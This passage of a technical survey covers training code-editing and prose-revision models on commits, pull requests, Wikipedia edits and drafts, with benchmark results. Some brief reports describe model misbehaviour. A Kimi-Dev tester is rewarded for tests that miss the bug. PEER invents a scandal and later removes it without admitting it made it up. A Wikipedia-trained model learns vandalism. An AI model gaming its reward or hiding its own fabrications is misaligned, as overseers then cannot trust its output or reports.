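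*Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for predicting code changes that draws on CommitPack. It is built on a diffusion language model, which fills in many blanked-out tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Such models normally start with a row of blanks, but this one starts with the old code and gives every token a label: keep it, delete it, replace it with a blank, or insert a blank before it. The model then fills the blanks and repeats the process until nothing changes.

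For the page-count fix, the model would keep almost all of the function instead of writing it out again. It would insert a blank before `results` and more before the double slash, then fill the first with a bracket and the others with `+ per_page - 1)`. The researchers call this series of states an edit path. They construct the intermediate states by aligning the old code with the new, so the path may differ from the one the programmer took.

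Since nearly all the labels are "keep", a model could get a low loss by never editing anything. Xu and colleagues therefore weight the labels:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵢ w(dₜᵢ) log p(dₜᵢ | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the code at step t, dₜᵢ is the correct label for its i-th token, and the weight w is 5 for insertions, deletions and replacements and 1 for everything else. Training also samples the finished code, for which the right decision is to keep every token, so the model sees examples with nothing left to fix. Plain pairs of old and new code lack such examples.

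They trained the model on 87 billion tokens of commits, then fine-tuned it mainly on 30 million examples of next edits with the recent edits attached. The last stage used the model's own attempts. In one version, they trained it to prefer steps towards the correct edit over steps towards a wrong edit it had produced. In the other, they used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model when the resulting code was exactly right.

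The evaluation has five sets of cases. Two contain cases where the model should suggest an edit. "Act" covers edits in general, and "Multi-line" covers changes that affect several lines together. "Stay" contains cases where the model should suggest nothing. The other two sets are used to measure errors. "Roll-back" is the share of cases in which the model wrongly undoes what the programmer has just done, and "Delete" is the share in which it removes valid code. The table leaves out Multi-line, which has only 19 cases.

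| Model | Act | Stay | Roll-back errors | Delete errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's earlier left-to-right model | 45.9% | 91.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Diff Diffusion, commits only | 41.8% | 89.2% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| With fine-tuning on next edits | 49.2% | 89.2% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| With fine-tuning and preference training | 49.2% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| With fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 96.4% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

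After training only on commits, the model left the code unchanged in 89% of the Stay cases. Fine-tuning on more edits made it better at editing but no better at leaving code unchanged. The last stage, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, raised the Stay score by 7 points, or 20 of the 278 cases, and the Act score by one case out of 122. However, the resulting model made slightly more roll-back errors than any other version, with 20 in 200 compared with 14 for the version trained only on commits.

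As with Seed-Coder, the commits' contribution is hard to determine because Xu and colleagues report no version trained without them. The method's clearest benefit is speed. In a trial with real users, the median suggestion took 71 milliseconds to compute, compared with 116 for the earlier model, while users accepted about the same share of suggestions (24.0% versus 23.8%).

### What a repair test leaves out

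HumanEvalFix is still in use. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a paper on output formats for code editing, includes it among four benchmarks. It is a useful measure, but only of the first ability distinguished at the start, editing a given text. The prompt supplies a short function and asks for a repair, which reveals that there is a bug and roughly where it is. The tests show what the correct behaviour would be. Since all 164 functions are faulty, a model's score would not fall if it also tried to "repair" correct functions.

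A model that has just written the page-count function hasn't been told that the function is wrong, and it may have no test with 41 results. Also, a person inserted the bugs in HumanEvalFix, so they aren't the model's own errors. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model will notice its own bugs, and a rise in the score after training on commits doesn't show that the training made this more likely.

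The training objective has the same gap. By the time somebody writes "Count the partly filled last page", they have already noticed the fault, and the model receives that discovery as part of its input. It then learns to make the correction. Learning the factor p(message | old code) comes closer to learning to notice faults, but HumanEvalPack has no task that tests this, such as picking out the faulty functions from a mix of faulty and sound ones. Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on the full examples with training only on the responses, and the repair scores were 30.4% and 29.8%, respectively. This suggests that learning to predict the inputs made little difference to repair, but leaves open whether it helps a model notice faults.

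The Stay cases in Xu and colleagues' evaluation at least make the model judge whether to act. But the code belongs to the programmer, and the model is judging what the programmer wants next, not whether the code is right. If the programmer's last edit introduced a bug, the best suggestion might be to undo it, and the evaluation has no set of cases that would reward that.

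## Pull requests and commit sequences in the training of coding agents

A commit message like "Count the partly filled last page" already names the fault, so a model trained on commits gets little practice at finding faults. A pull request often records how people found the fault. It can include the issue in which a user reported the problem, the reviewers' comments, and each patch (set of code changes) the programmer tried before maintainers accepted the result. Developers now train coding agents on all of these, though much of this work uses only the final patch.

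### What a pull request adds to a commit

Suppose a user opens an issue to report that the last search result never appears. A programmer opens a pull request, and its first commit changes the page-count function to this:

```
    return results // per_page + 1
```

With 41 results this gives 5 pages, as it should. But a reviewer comments that 40 results now also give 5 pages, and the last one is empty. The programmer adds a second commit with the formula `(results + per_page - 1) // per_page`, and the project merges the pull request.

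The overall diff contains only the original bug and the final line. The full record also contains a failed fix, the reason it failed, and a better fix by the same person. This is closer to self-correction than anything in a single commit, although the person made the correction after the reviewer pointed out the fault.

A project's main history may not keep this record. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, explains that squashing condenses the pull request into a single commit. A developer who collects commits only from the main branch would miss the programmer's first attempt.

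In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) recovered full pull requests by combining a public log of GitHub events from 2015 to August 2024 with copies of 4.6 million repositories. For each merged pull request, they put the issues, comments and commits in order and retrieved the code as it stood when the programmer started work. They collected 24 million pull requests and kept about 11 million after removing automated and trivial ones.

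Most raw pull requests are poor training material. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* collected 16.4 million of them and found that 38% changed no source code in the target languages, 25% appeared to come from bots, and 24.5% had never been merged or approved. These groups overlap, and 18.6% of the pull requests had none of the faults it checked for.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on midtraining for coding agents, points out that even a complete commit history shows which files changed but not how the programmer found them, what else they read first, or how test results led them to revise their work.

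In a side experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a model on the full record of each pull request, in order. They formatted it as a conversation in which the user supplies the issue and the code, and later the reviewers' comments, while the assistant replies with commits. The user's turns are masked out of the loss, so the model learns to write only the assistant's turns. In the page-count example, it would learn to write the second commit after reading the reviewer's comment, but it would also learn to write the faulty first commit, because both are assistant turns.

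After 500 billion tokens of this midtraining and some fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model resolved 31.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. This was a strong result for such a small model in early 2025, but the training also weakened its general abilities. The paper includes no comparison with a model trained only on the final patches, so it is unclear whether the comments and earlier attempts helped.

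### Reinforcement learning on merged patches

The main method in *SWE-RL* uses the issue and the final patch but not the review or the earlier attempts. It works as follows:

1. The researchers select pull requests that have a linked issue reporting a bug and that change program code.
2. They give the model the issue and the full text of every file that the pull request changed. They add some related files that it left alone, because without these, models learned to edit every file they saw.
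3. The model writes out its reasoning and then a patch, in the form of search-and-replace edits. Each edit quotes the lines to find and gives the lines to put in their place.
4. The model makes 16 attempts at each issue, and a program scores each patch by how closely its text resembles the merged one.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

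The reward R for an attempt is

R = −1 if the patch is not in the required format

R = 2M / T otherwise

Here M is the number of characters that a standard Python function can match, in order, between the model's patch and the merged one, and T is the total number of characters in both. The reward is therefore 1 for an identical patch and 0 for one with nothing in common. To decide how strongly to encourage or discourage attempt i, the method compares its reward with those of the other attempts at the same issue:

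Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Nothing in this procedure runs the code, so it works for any repository, including ones that nobody can easily install and test.

Wei and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2025 this was the best result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Reaching that score required 500 candidate patches per issue and tests to choose between them. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%. By October 2026, the larger of two models trained by Singhal and colleagues resolved 74.3% with a single patch per issue.

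The researchers also ran a simpler test in which they supplied the right files and allowed one attempt. The original Llama model fixed 5.4% of the issues and the model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 34.8%, but much of this gap comes from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's patches were in the required format. A fairer comparison is with a Llama model that they fine-tuned on worked solutions based on the same pull requests. It got the format right about as often as the reinforcement learning model, and it fixed 29.6% of the issues. On this evidence, reinforcement learning raised the fix rate by about 5 percentage points more than imitation did.

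Wei and colleagues also tested the three models on tasks other than fixing issues:

| Task | Original Llama | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python functions | 76.2% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| Predicting a function's output | 61.9% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Maths, only the requested answer format accepted | 63.2% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| Maths, another common format also accepted | 70.9% | 71.7% | 73.7% |
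| General knowledge | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

The researchers present this as evidence that reinforcement learning on pull requests improves reasoning in general. The improvement in predicting what code does is large, but the fine-tuned model improved almost as much. In maths, the gain is 10.5 points when only answers in the requested format count, but 2.8 points when another common format is also accepted, so most of the gain comes from following the formatting instructions. Still, training on a single narrow task did not make the model worse at other tasks, as it might have.

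The trained model also began to re-examine its first guesses. In one example, it identifies a particular line as the possible cause, rules it out and looks elsewhere. The researchers give selected examples of this behaviour but do not count how often it occurs. The merged patches contain no reasoning for the model to copy, so the training probably amplified something Llama could already do, as in the number-puzzle experiment by Gandhi and colleagues.

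### Why likeness to a human fix is a weak reward

The page-count function shows how this reward can go wrong. Compare two possible replacements for the faulty line with the merged one, using the same similarity formula on that line alone:

| Replacement | Is it correct? | Similarity to the merged line |
|---|---|---|
| `return results // per_page + 1` | No, it adds an empty page at 40 results | 0.71 |
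| `return math.ceil(results / per_page)` | Yes | 0.66 |

The faulty line would receive a higher reward than the correct one because it shares more characters with what the programmer wrote. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage a model from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

A reward of 1 for exactly matching the programmer's fix and 0 for anything else worked less well than partial credit for similar text, which gives the model something to learn from when its fix isn't identical. With the exact-match reward, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because programmers fix bugs in so many different ways.

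*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends making test results the main reward wherever the code can run and using similarity only to supplement them. It also warns against adding the two in a way that lets a high similarity score make up for a failed test.

Tests are hard to set up, however, because each repository needs its own working installation. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), this had limited earlier projects to around 10,000 problems. The paper keeps a reward based on similarity but changes how it is calculated. A patch receives 1 if it matches the merged one exactly, 0 if it leaves the code unchanged, −1 if it fails to parse, and otherwise a score for similarity in meaning rather than wording. This may be fairer to the `math.ceil` version, but it still compares every patch with one person's solution.

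*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) switched to tests and also stopped relying on human-written issues. One model both planted bugs in real repositories and repaired them. It planted some bugs by deleting code and others by using the git log to undo past changes, so old repairs became a source of new bugs. The model received the highest reward for planting bugs that it could repair only occasionally, and a penalty for bugs that it always or never repaired.

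When a repair failed, the researchers left the failed patch in the code and used the resulting code as a new problem, so the model practised on its own errors as well as on planted bugs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.4 points, and throughout training it scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and tests.

However, the model's failed patches appeared as ordinary code in a repository. The researchers had also deleted the git history so the model could not look up the original code. The model could learn to repair the kinds of mistakes it makes, but it could not recognise them as its own and had no incentive to admit them.

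### A fixer and a tester

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, combined commit sequences with a reward based on tests. At the company Moonshot AI, they started from a general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and gave it about 150 billion tokens of midtraining from three sources:

- About 50 billion tokens came from final patches, each placed after the issue and the files to change.
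- About 20 billion tokens came from the commit sequences of pull requests. The researchers treated each commit message as a step of reasoning and the code change as the action that followed.
- About 20 billion tokens were synthetic. In these, a model reasons about which files to change or works through an issue as an agent would. The researchers repeated this data four times.

Because of the repetition, more than half of the 150 billion tokens were synthetic and only about an eighth were human commit sequences. In some of the synthetic data, the researchers had a simulated agent open a file that a model had wrongly selected, then inserted a sentence such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". They hoped this would make the trained model more reflective.

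They then fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and used reinforcement learning to train it in two roles. The fixer writes a patch and earns a reward of 1 if the patch passes all the tests for the issue, and 0 otherwise. The tester writes a test and earns 1 if the test fails on the faulty code and passes once the real fix is applied. For the page-count bug, a test that expects 5 pages for 41 results would earn the reward, but one that expects 4 pages for 40 results would not, because the faulty code already passes it.

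When it tackles a new issue, the model writes 40 patches and 40 sets of tests. The procedure discards test sets that don't fail on the original code, runs every patch against the rest and gives patch i the score

Sᵢ = Σⱼ FP(i, j) / Σⱼ F(j) + Σⱼ PP(i, j) / Σⱼ P(j)

F(j) is the number of tests in set j that fail before the patch, and P(j) is the number that pass. FP(i, j) is the number of failing tests that patch i makes pass, and PP(i, j) is the number of passing tests that still pass. A patch therefore scores higher for fixing the reported problem and for not breaking anything else, and the patch with the highest score is selected.

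This procedure raised the share of issues resolved in SWE-bench Verified from 48.0%, with one patch and one test, to 60.4%. The same model writes the patches and the tests that expose their faults, which makes the procedure a useful form of self-checking. But if the model misreads an issue in both roles, a faulty patch will pass a faulty test. Yang and colleagues found that the tester was sometimes rewarded for tests that did not fully reproduce the bug. Choosing between the patches with the benchmark's own tests would have resolved more issues, so the model's tests failed to identify some good patches.

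The researchers also measured whether the training improved what they call reflection. They took the original Qwen model and the versions saved after midtraining, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, and trained each on the same 5,016 logs of an agent at work. Each version then made three attempts at all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, this time as an agent that could run tests and revise its patch. Another model read the resulting logs and marked the point at which the agent had finished its first patch but had not yet tested it. The researchers counted how many attempts would have succeeded at that point and how many succeeded in the end:

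| Version | Solved at first patch | Solved at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 484 | 578 | 94 |
| After all the training | 605 | 718 | 113 |

The gain rose by 19 cases, which is small for 1,500 attempts. The increase looks somewhat larger as a share of the attempts still failing at the first patch, where the gain went from about 9% to nearly 13%. Yang and colleagues call the measure "coarse-grained" because the later stage includes writing tests as well as reconsidering the patch, so a model that had only improved at writing tests would also show a larger gain.

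The measure also covers only correction after feedback, because the agent sees test results before it revises. The comparison reflects the effect of all the training, including the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning, so the commit sequences may have contributed little or nothing to the 19 extra cases.

### Cleaner pull requests

*Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* tests how much data preparation matters. The researchers converted each pull request into search-and-replace edits because diffs contain line numbers, which models often get wrong. Each edit quotes the shortest piece of old code that appears only once in the file. The researchers applied the edits to the old files and kept the pull request only if the result matched the merged code exactly. They also added the text of any linked issue, because many descriptions contain little more than "Fixes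 #123".

The resulting training set contains 2 million pull requests in 12 languages, or 17.7 billion tokens. It keeps some of the discussion but combines the successive patches into one overall change, so a failed first attempt like the one in the page-count example would disappear.

The researchers used this data to midtrain a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned it to choose the files to change, find the relevant functions and write the patch. Some fine-tuning examples included irrelevant files, for which the correct answer was to change nothing. Including these examples also raised the final score on SWE-bench Verified, from 27.4% to 30.6%. The table shows the results for different midtraining data, each followed by the same fine-tuning.

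| Midtraining data | Edit format | Linked issues | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.6% |
| Lightly filtered pull requests, 17.4 billion tokens | Diff | No | 20.4% |
| Cleaned pull requests, Python only | Diff | Yes | 24.4% |
| Cleaned pull requests, Python only | Search and replace | No | 25.7% |
| Cleaned pull requests, Python only | Search and replace | Yes | 27.8% |
| Cleaned pull requests, all 12 languages | Search and replace | Yes | 30.6% |

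Careful preparation mattered more than quantity. The Python portion contains only 3.8 billion tokens but helped much more than 17.4 billion tokens of lightly filtered data. The edit format accounts for 3.4 points and the linked issues for 2.1.

Part of the benefit of the search-and-replace format may come from consistency, because the model also had to use that format in fine-tuning and in the test. But the cleaned data also helped when the researchers instead fine-tuned the models as agents on 491 logs of successful work, raising the score from 19.5% to 24.7%.

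The type of data also affected how well the model solved ordinary programming problems. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell from 54.1% to 47.6% during midtraining on the lightly filtered diffs. With the cleaned data, it rose to 59.8%.

The limits of commit messages help explain why linked issues are valuable. An issue usually describes a symptom, such as a missing search result, so the model has to work out the cause. This gives the model practice at diagnosing faults, although someone else has already noticed them.

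### What remains after agents' logs are added

Coding agents now learn much from agent traces, which are logs of an agent opening files, running commands, reading the output and making changes. Traces include steps that human histories omit, such as a failed test and the recovery from it. The October 2026 study by Singhal and colleagues is the most informative test of how much human histories still add, because they trained models with and without traces and then gave every model the same fine-tuning.

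Their midtraining blend consisted of:

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Pull requests, with linked issues where available | 40.8% |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% |
| Data repeated from pretraining | 20.0% |
| Agent traces | 10.0% |
| Long documents | 5.0% |
| Diff data | 3.0% |
| Build and test logs | 1.2% |

The diff data consists of the multi-file examples and single-file histories described earlier. The histories, which the researchers call code-evolution documents, make up about a fifth of the diff data and only around 0.6% of the blend. Some of the pull requests also include successive patches.

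In an early experiment, the researchers midtrained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, one on the full blend and the other on a version without the traces. They then fine-tuned both copies and the original model on a shared set of 100 billion tokens, mostly further agent traces.

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
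| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Blend without agent traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Full blend | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The full blend added 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.8 without the traces. The researchers trained each version once and warn that differences of one or two points may be chance, so the 0.8-point gain could easily be chance too. After a shorter round of fine-tuning, the model without traces scored a point below the original.

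The human data looks a little more useful across harnesses, the programs through which an agent reads files and runs commands. The average score on SWE-bench Verified across six harnesses was 48.1% without midtraining, 49.9% with the blend that left out traces, and 59.8% with the full blend. Most of the gain again came from the traces.

These are small effects compared with the 13 points that cleaned pull requests added to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. *daVinci-Dev* supports this explanation. It midtrained a 72-billion-parameter model on 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests, with the commits in order and the messages rewritten by another model to be more informative. This midtraining raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.0% to 46.4% after light fine-tuning on agent traces, but only from 56.6% to 58.2% after fine-tuning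 on a larger and better set of traces. With only the Python pull requests, the score was 56.5%, no better than without midtraining.

Good traces seem to teach a model much of what it would otherwise learn from pull requests about resolving issues. Pull requests made more difference when there was no fine-tuning. A version of *daVinci-Dev* midtrained only on agent traces scored 47.1%, and adding the Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%.

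However, the traces in the study by Singhal and colleagues came from other models, so they show recovery from errors that the trained model did not make. The results also depend on the loss mask, which sets the tokens the model learns to predict. Training a model to predict command output as well as the agent's actions lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified from 37.8% to 27.5%.

Singhal and colleagues tested the diff data on LoCoDiff, a benchmark that gives a model the complete git history of a file and asks for the file's final state. They trained two models on 10 billion tokens each, one without diff data and the other with diff data as half of its training mix. The model trained with diff data reproduced 29.8% of the files exactly, compared with 1.3% for the other model. They did not test the diff data separately on SWE-bench after fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much it helps a model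 resolve issues.

This is a large improvement, but the task closely resembles the code-evolution documents. It requires a model to track what each commit did to the file, but not to judge whether the commit was a good idea. In the page-count example, a model could apply both of the programmer's commits perfectly without noticing that the first one was wrong.

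## Learning to revise prose from Wikipedia and drafts

Most prose has no equivalent of the tests a programmer can run to see whether a patch works. If an editor changes the year of somebody's death, the sentence doesn't show which year is right. Researchers who train models on prose revisions therefore mostly measure whether a model's edit resembles the one a person made. Most of their data comes from Wikipedia, though a few projects have recorded drafts.

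### Modelling a document's history

Reid and Neubig trained a model to predict each version of a document from the ones before it. Long articles have too many versions for a model to read them all, so in practice they gave it only the latest few. They also divided the prediction of the next version, xᵢ, into two steps:

p(xᵢ | recent versions) = p(eᵢ | recent versions) × p(xᵢ | eᵢ, recent versions)

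Here eᵢ is a list that labels each token of the old version as keep, delete, replace, or insert after. To turn "She died from an illness" into "She died in 1949 from an illness", the model would mark an insertion after "died", keep the other words, and then write "in 1949".

The model was trained on 2.5 million Wikipedia edits. Its perplexity on new edits was 57.3 when it saw only the current version, 53.9 when it also saw one earlier edit, and 50.8 when it saw two. On edits to Python code, perplexity fell similarly, from 34.2 to 29.5. Three people also rated, from 1 to 5, how natural the model's own edits looked. The average rating was 2.5 when the model saw no earlier edits and 3.2 when it saw one.

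Some of this gain comes from easy corrections. When an editor removes spam, the article often returns to an earlier version, so a model that has seen the previous edit can largely copy the lost text back. For these edits, giving the model one earlier edit lowered the perplexity of the restored words from 123.9 to 67.8.

Training a model on a raw revision history also teaches it to vandalise, and this model learned to do so from the spam. Starting from a sentence about Europe, one version replaced most of the sentence with random letters and then partly restored it. Another added an insult about France.

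### Plan, edit, explain, repeat

At Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, built a model around the steps of a human edit. Suppose an article says "She died in 1945 from an illness", and the model also has an obituary printed in 1949. The loop would run as follows:

1. **Plan.** The model reads the text and up to three documents, and writes a short plan such as "correct year of death". A user can supply the plan instead.
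2. **Edit.** The model writes the paragraph out again with 1949 in place of 1945. It can add a citation to the obituary.
3. **Explain.** A model trained for the purpose compares the two versions and describes the change, for example "year corrected from obituary". The explanation may be the same as the plan, but it comes after the edit.
4. **Repeat.** The new paragraph becomes the input for another round. The loop ends when the text stops changing or reaches a set limit.

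The main model learns p(plan, new text | old text, documents). Because the plan comes before the new text, a person can write the plan and have the model generate the new text from it.

Wikipedia has no separate plans and explanations, so Schick and colleagues used the edit summary for both. They used the pages cited in the edited paragraphs as documents and filled any gaps with a search engine. They removed edits that somebody later reverted, which excluded much of the vandalism that Reid and Neubig's model learned. They trained the main version of their model, which has 3 billion parameters, on about five million edits.

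Many edits have no useful summary or no available source, and most text outside Wikipedia has no public history. Schick and colleagues therefore trained three companion models to fill in the missing parts:

- PEER-Undo starts from the newer text and guesses what it looked like before the last edit. Given the sentence with 1949, it might remove the year or change it. The main model can then learn to reverse that change.
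- PEER-Explain starts from both versions and writes a description of the edit, which can replace a poor summary or a missing one.
- PEER-Document writes an imitation source, such as an obituary that mentions 1949. Schick and colleagues used these only in training.

To choose a new plan, they generated several descriptions e¹, …, eᵏ and kept the one that made the real edit most probable:

chosen plan = the eʲ with the highest p(new text | old text, documents, eʲ)

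On its own, this rule would favour plans like "change 1945 to 1949", which leave the model nothing to work out. For 80% of the plans, PEER-Explain was therefore not allowed to use words that appear in the edit.

### Which parts of PEER helped

In a test on new Wikipedia edits, PEER's output exactly matched the editor's version 23.1% of the time when it had both the editor's summary and the documents. The rate fell to 19.8% without the documents, 18.0% without the summary and 13.5% without either. Exact match is a strict test, since many edits could reasonably have been worded differently.

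The benefit of the documents is probably overstated because the search engine that found them had access to the edited text as well as the original. In the example, it could have searched for an obituary that mentions 1949, but a user who doesn't know the right year couldn't.

PEER-Undo helped in domains where the researchers withheld the edit histories. On politics questions from the StackExchange forums, the overlap between PEER's changes and those of the human editors rose from 6.8% to 11.6% after training on reconstructed edits. On gardening questions, it rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. These are large relative gains, but most of the model's changes still differed from those of the human editors.

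Training on plans from PEER-Explain also made PEER better at following ordinary instructions. Its average SARI score across six editing tasks rose from 42.0 to 43.6, while enlarging the model to 11 billion parameters added only 0.7. SARI compares a rewrite with the original and a human reference, and rewards adding, deleting and keeping the right words. The table compares the smaller model with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters.

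| Task | Text left unchanged | InstructGPT | PEER, one round | PEER, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | 26.7 | 62.3 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| Simplifying sentences | 20.7 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 36.1 |
| Improving fluency, coherence and clarity | 30.5 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Making biased sentences neutral | 31.9 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Updating an article from documents | 29.8 | 37.5 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
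| Inserting a sentence based on documents | 33.6 | 29.2 | 35.5 | 35.2 |
| Average | 28.9 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 43.1 |

PEER's lead after one round comes from the last three tasks, which closely resemble everyday Wikipedia editing. InstructGPT did slightly better on the other three. By this measure, training on Wikipedia edits made a small model very good at Wikipedia-style editing, but not better at editing in general than a much larger model trained on human instructions.

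The two tasks with documents come closest to correcting facts. PEER clearly improved on the unchanged text when it updated articles, but it gained only about 2 points when it had to insert a supported sentence. It was good at citing sources, though, and put the right source in the right place in 74% of cases where an editor's only change had been to add a citation.

One of the researchers' editing sessions with PEER comes closer to self-correction. While the model was writing an introduction about itself, a user told it to add information about "the scandal". There was no scandal, and the model invented one about internet censorship. In the next round, the user gave no plan, and the model wrote its own, "remove unsourced claim", and deleted the passage.

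The model initiated this substantive correction. But it is a single example, and a person picked the best of three outputs at each step. The plan also describes the claim only as unsourced, as a Wikipedia editor would with anyone's unsupported sentence, and doesn't mention that the model made it up.

Schick and colleagues also compared PEER with a model trained on the same data to write in a single pass. Both wrote introductions to Wikipedia articles from documents. When PEER made its own plans, its text overlapped slightly less with the real introductions (37.7 against 38.4), but it scored higher on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the documents (40.6 against 38.7). But the researchers found many false or unsupported claims when they read PEER's output.

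### Grammar correction

Wikipedia data had its clearest early success in grammar correction, where the error is usually visible in the sentence itself. In 2019, Lichtarge and colleagues extracted 170 million pairs of passages from Wikipedia's revision history. The largest public set of human grammar corrections, from a website where language learners correct one another, had 1.9 million pairs.

The standard score for grammar correction combines precision P, the share of a model's changes that are right, with recall R, the share of the needed corrections that it makes:

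F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

This score gives more weight to precision than to recall because a wrong correction is worse than a missed one. A model trained only on Wikipedia revisions scored 46.1, compared with about 32 for one trained only on the learners' corrections. Fine-tuning the Wikipedia model on those corrections raised its score to about 56, with a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 36.2%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. A combination of eight models, some trained on artificial errors, reached 60.4, compared with 56.3 for the best earlier system that used only public data.

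Before fine-tuning, the model behaved more like a Wikipedia editor than a proofreader. It cut the opening words "Then we can see that" from a learner's sentence, which shortened it without correcting an error. After fine-tuning, it kept those words and changed only the grammar.

Lichtarge and colleagues also made an equally large set of artificial errors by translating Wikipedia sentences into another language and back. After the same fine-tuning, models trained on these errors scored about the same overall as models trained on the real revisions. They did better on prepositions and pronouns, while the models trained on real revisions did better on word forms, capital letters and spacing.

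### Revising more than once

People revise in several passes, so it seems natural to have a model do the same. The results depend on what determines when the model stops revising.

Lichtarge and colleagues let their model make another change only when it was confident enough. At each round, the procedure compared the cost of the best rewrite with the cost of leaving the sentence alone, where cost is the negative logarithm of the model's probability. It accepted the rewrite only if

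cost of rewriting / cost of leaving unchanged < threshold

One learner wrote "this is nto the pizzza that i ordering". The model fixed the spelling in the first round, the opening capital in the second, the verb in the third and the full stop in the fourth, then made no more changes. Working in rounds raised the fine-tuned model's score from 52.8 to 55.8. It found more errors, though its precision fell slightly.

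PEER's three-round results in the table are more mixed. Extra rounds helped with grammar and simplification, but when the task was to make a sentence neutral, the share of sentences that exactly matched the human version fell from 32.7% to 12.4%. A biased sentence often needs only a word or two removed, so a model that keeps editing will probably change parts that were already fine.

*Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (Kim, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes DELIteraTeR, a system that uses one model to decide where to edit and another to rewrite. The first model marks the passages that need work and labels each with the purpose of the edit: fluency, coherence, clarity or style. The second model then rewrites those passages. The process repeats until the first model marks nothing or the system reaches a limit.

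Kim and colleagues also found two ways in which repeated revision goes wrong. Sometimes each round removes more words until the text has lost part of its content. At other times, the system repeatedly makes a change in one round and undoes it in the next. They note that other revision models have these problems too, especially when their training data contains many deletions that change the meaning. A model can also lose content in a single step. When they labelled part of a learner's sentence as a coherence problem, DELIteraTeR cut the learner's disagreement with a claim about young people and their communities down to "I disagree."

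One proposal is to stop revising when an automatic score such as SARI starts to fall. That works in an experiment, but SARI needs a human reference, which someone revising a new document doesn't have.

Their main remedy was to change the data. They discarded nearly 40% of an existing revision dataset because the edits added, removed or changed too much content, and they added grammar, simplification and style examples from elsewhere. On a general revision test, the system scored 64.1, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier system built on the same dataset. A version trained only on the filtered dataset scored 62.5, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the added examples. However, they had filtered the test in the same way, which favours a model that has learned to preserve meaning. Linguists also preferred DELIteraTeR's revisions to those of human editors overall, but that comparison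 also excluded changes of meaning.

### Edit summaries as instructions

*RewriteLM* turned edit summaries into instructions and used far less data than Schick and colleagues did. Its training set has 24,384 examples, about three-quarters of them from Wikipedia and the rest written by language models.

They used it to fine-tune PaLM 2, one of Google's general models, and tested the result on 1,629 rewriting tasks. The SARI score rose from 28.6 to 40.9, compared with 40.0 for ChatGPT. Much of the gain came from learning to follow instructions, since the same model scored 38.5 when fine-tuned on a general set of instructions.

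The developers then added reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on pairs of good and bad rewrites. They counted a rewrite as bad if it changed too little, or if another model judged that the old and new texts didn't support each other. This left SARI about the same, at 40.7, but the rewrites preserved the original meaning better. Five language experts rated 80 examples on a scale from 0 to 2, and gave the final model 1.65 for following instructions and 1.84 for preserving content. ChatGPT received 1.48 and 1.78, and human writers received 1.83 and 1.95.

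The same reward seems to have made the model worse at small corrections. On a grammar test, reinforcement learning lowered its score for matching the reference wording from 40.4 to 22.9. Leaving every sentence unchanged would have scored 40.5. Correcting one verb changes very little text, and the reward treats small changes as failures.

Like the filter on the training data, it would reject many factual corrections, such as changing the year of a death from 1945 to 1949. This makes the model less likely to correct false claims in the text.

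### What drafts add

A saved Wikipedia edit, like a git commit, omits whatever its author typed and deleted before saving. In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) captured these changes for academic papers with a browser extension that logged keystrokes in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents. Ten graduate students in computer science used it for four months while they wrote five papers.

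The resulting dataset contains 61,504 writing actions, in which the students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. Almost no trace of those deletions remains in a finished paper. In 57% of working sessions, the students switched among at least three kinds of work, such as drafting a sentence, adding a citation and rewording earlier text.

Annotators gave each action one of 15 intentions. Writing new text accounts for 57.4% of the actions and revision for about a quarter. The revisions break down as follows:

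| Purpose of the revision | Share of all actions |
|---|---|
| Making text clearer or more concise | 11.5% |
| Moving text or objects | 3.7% |
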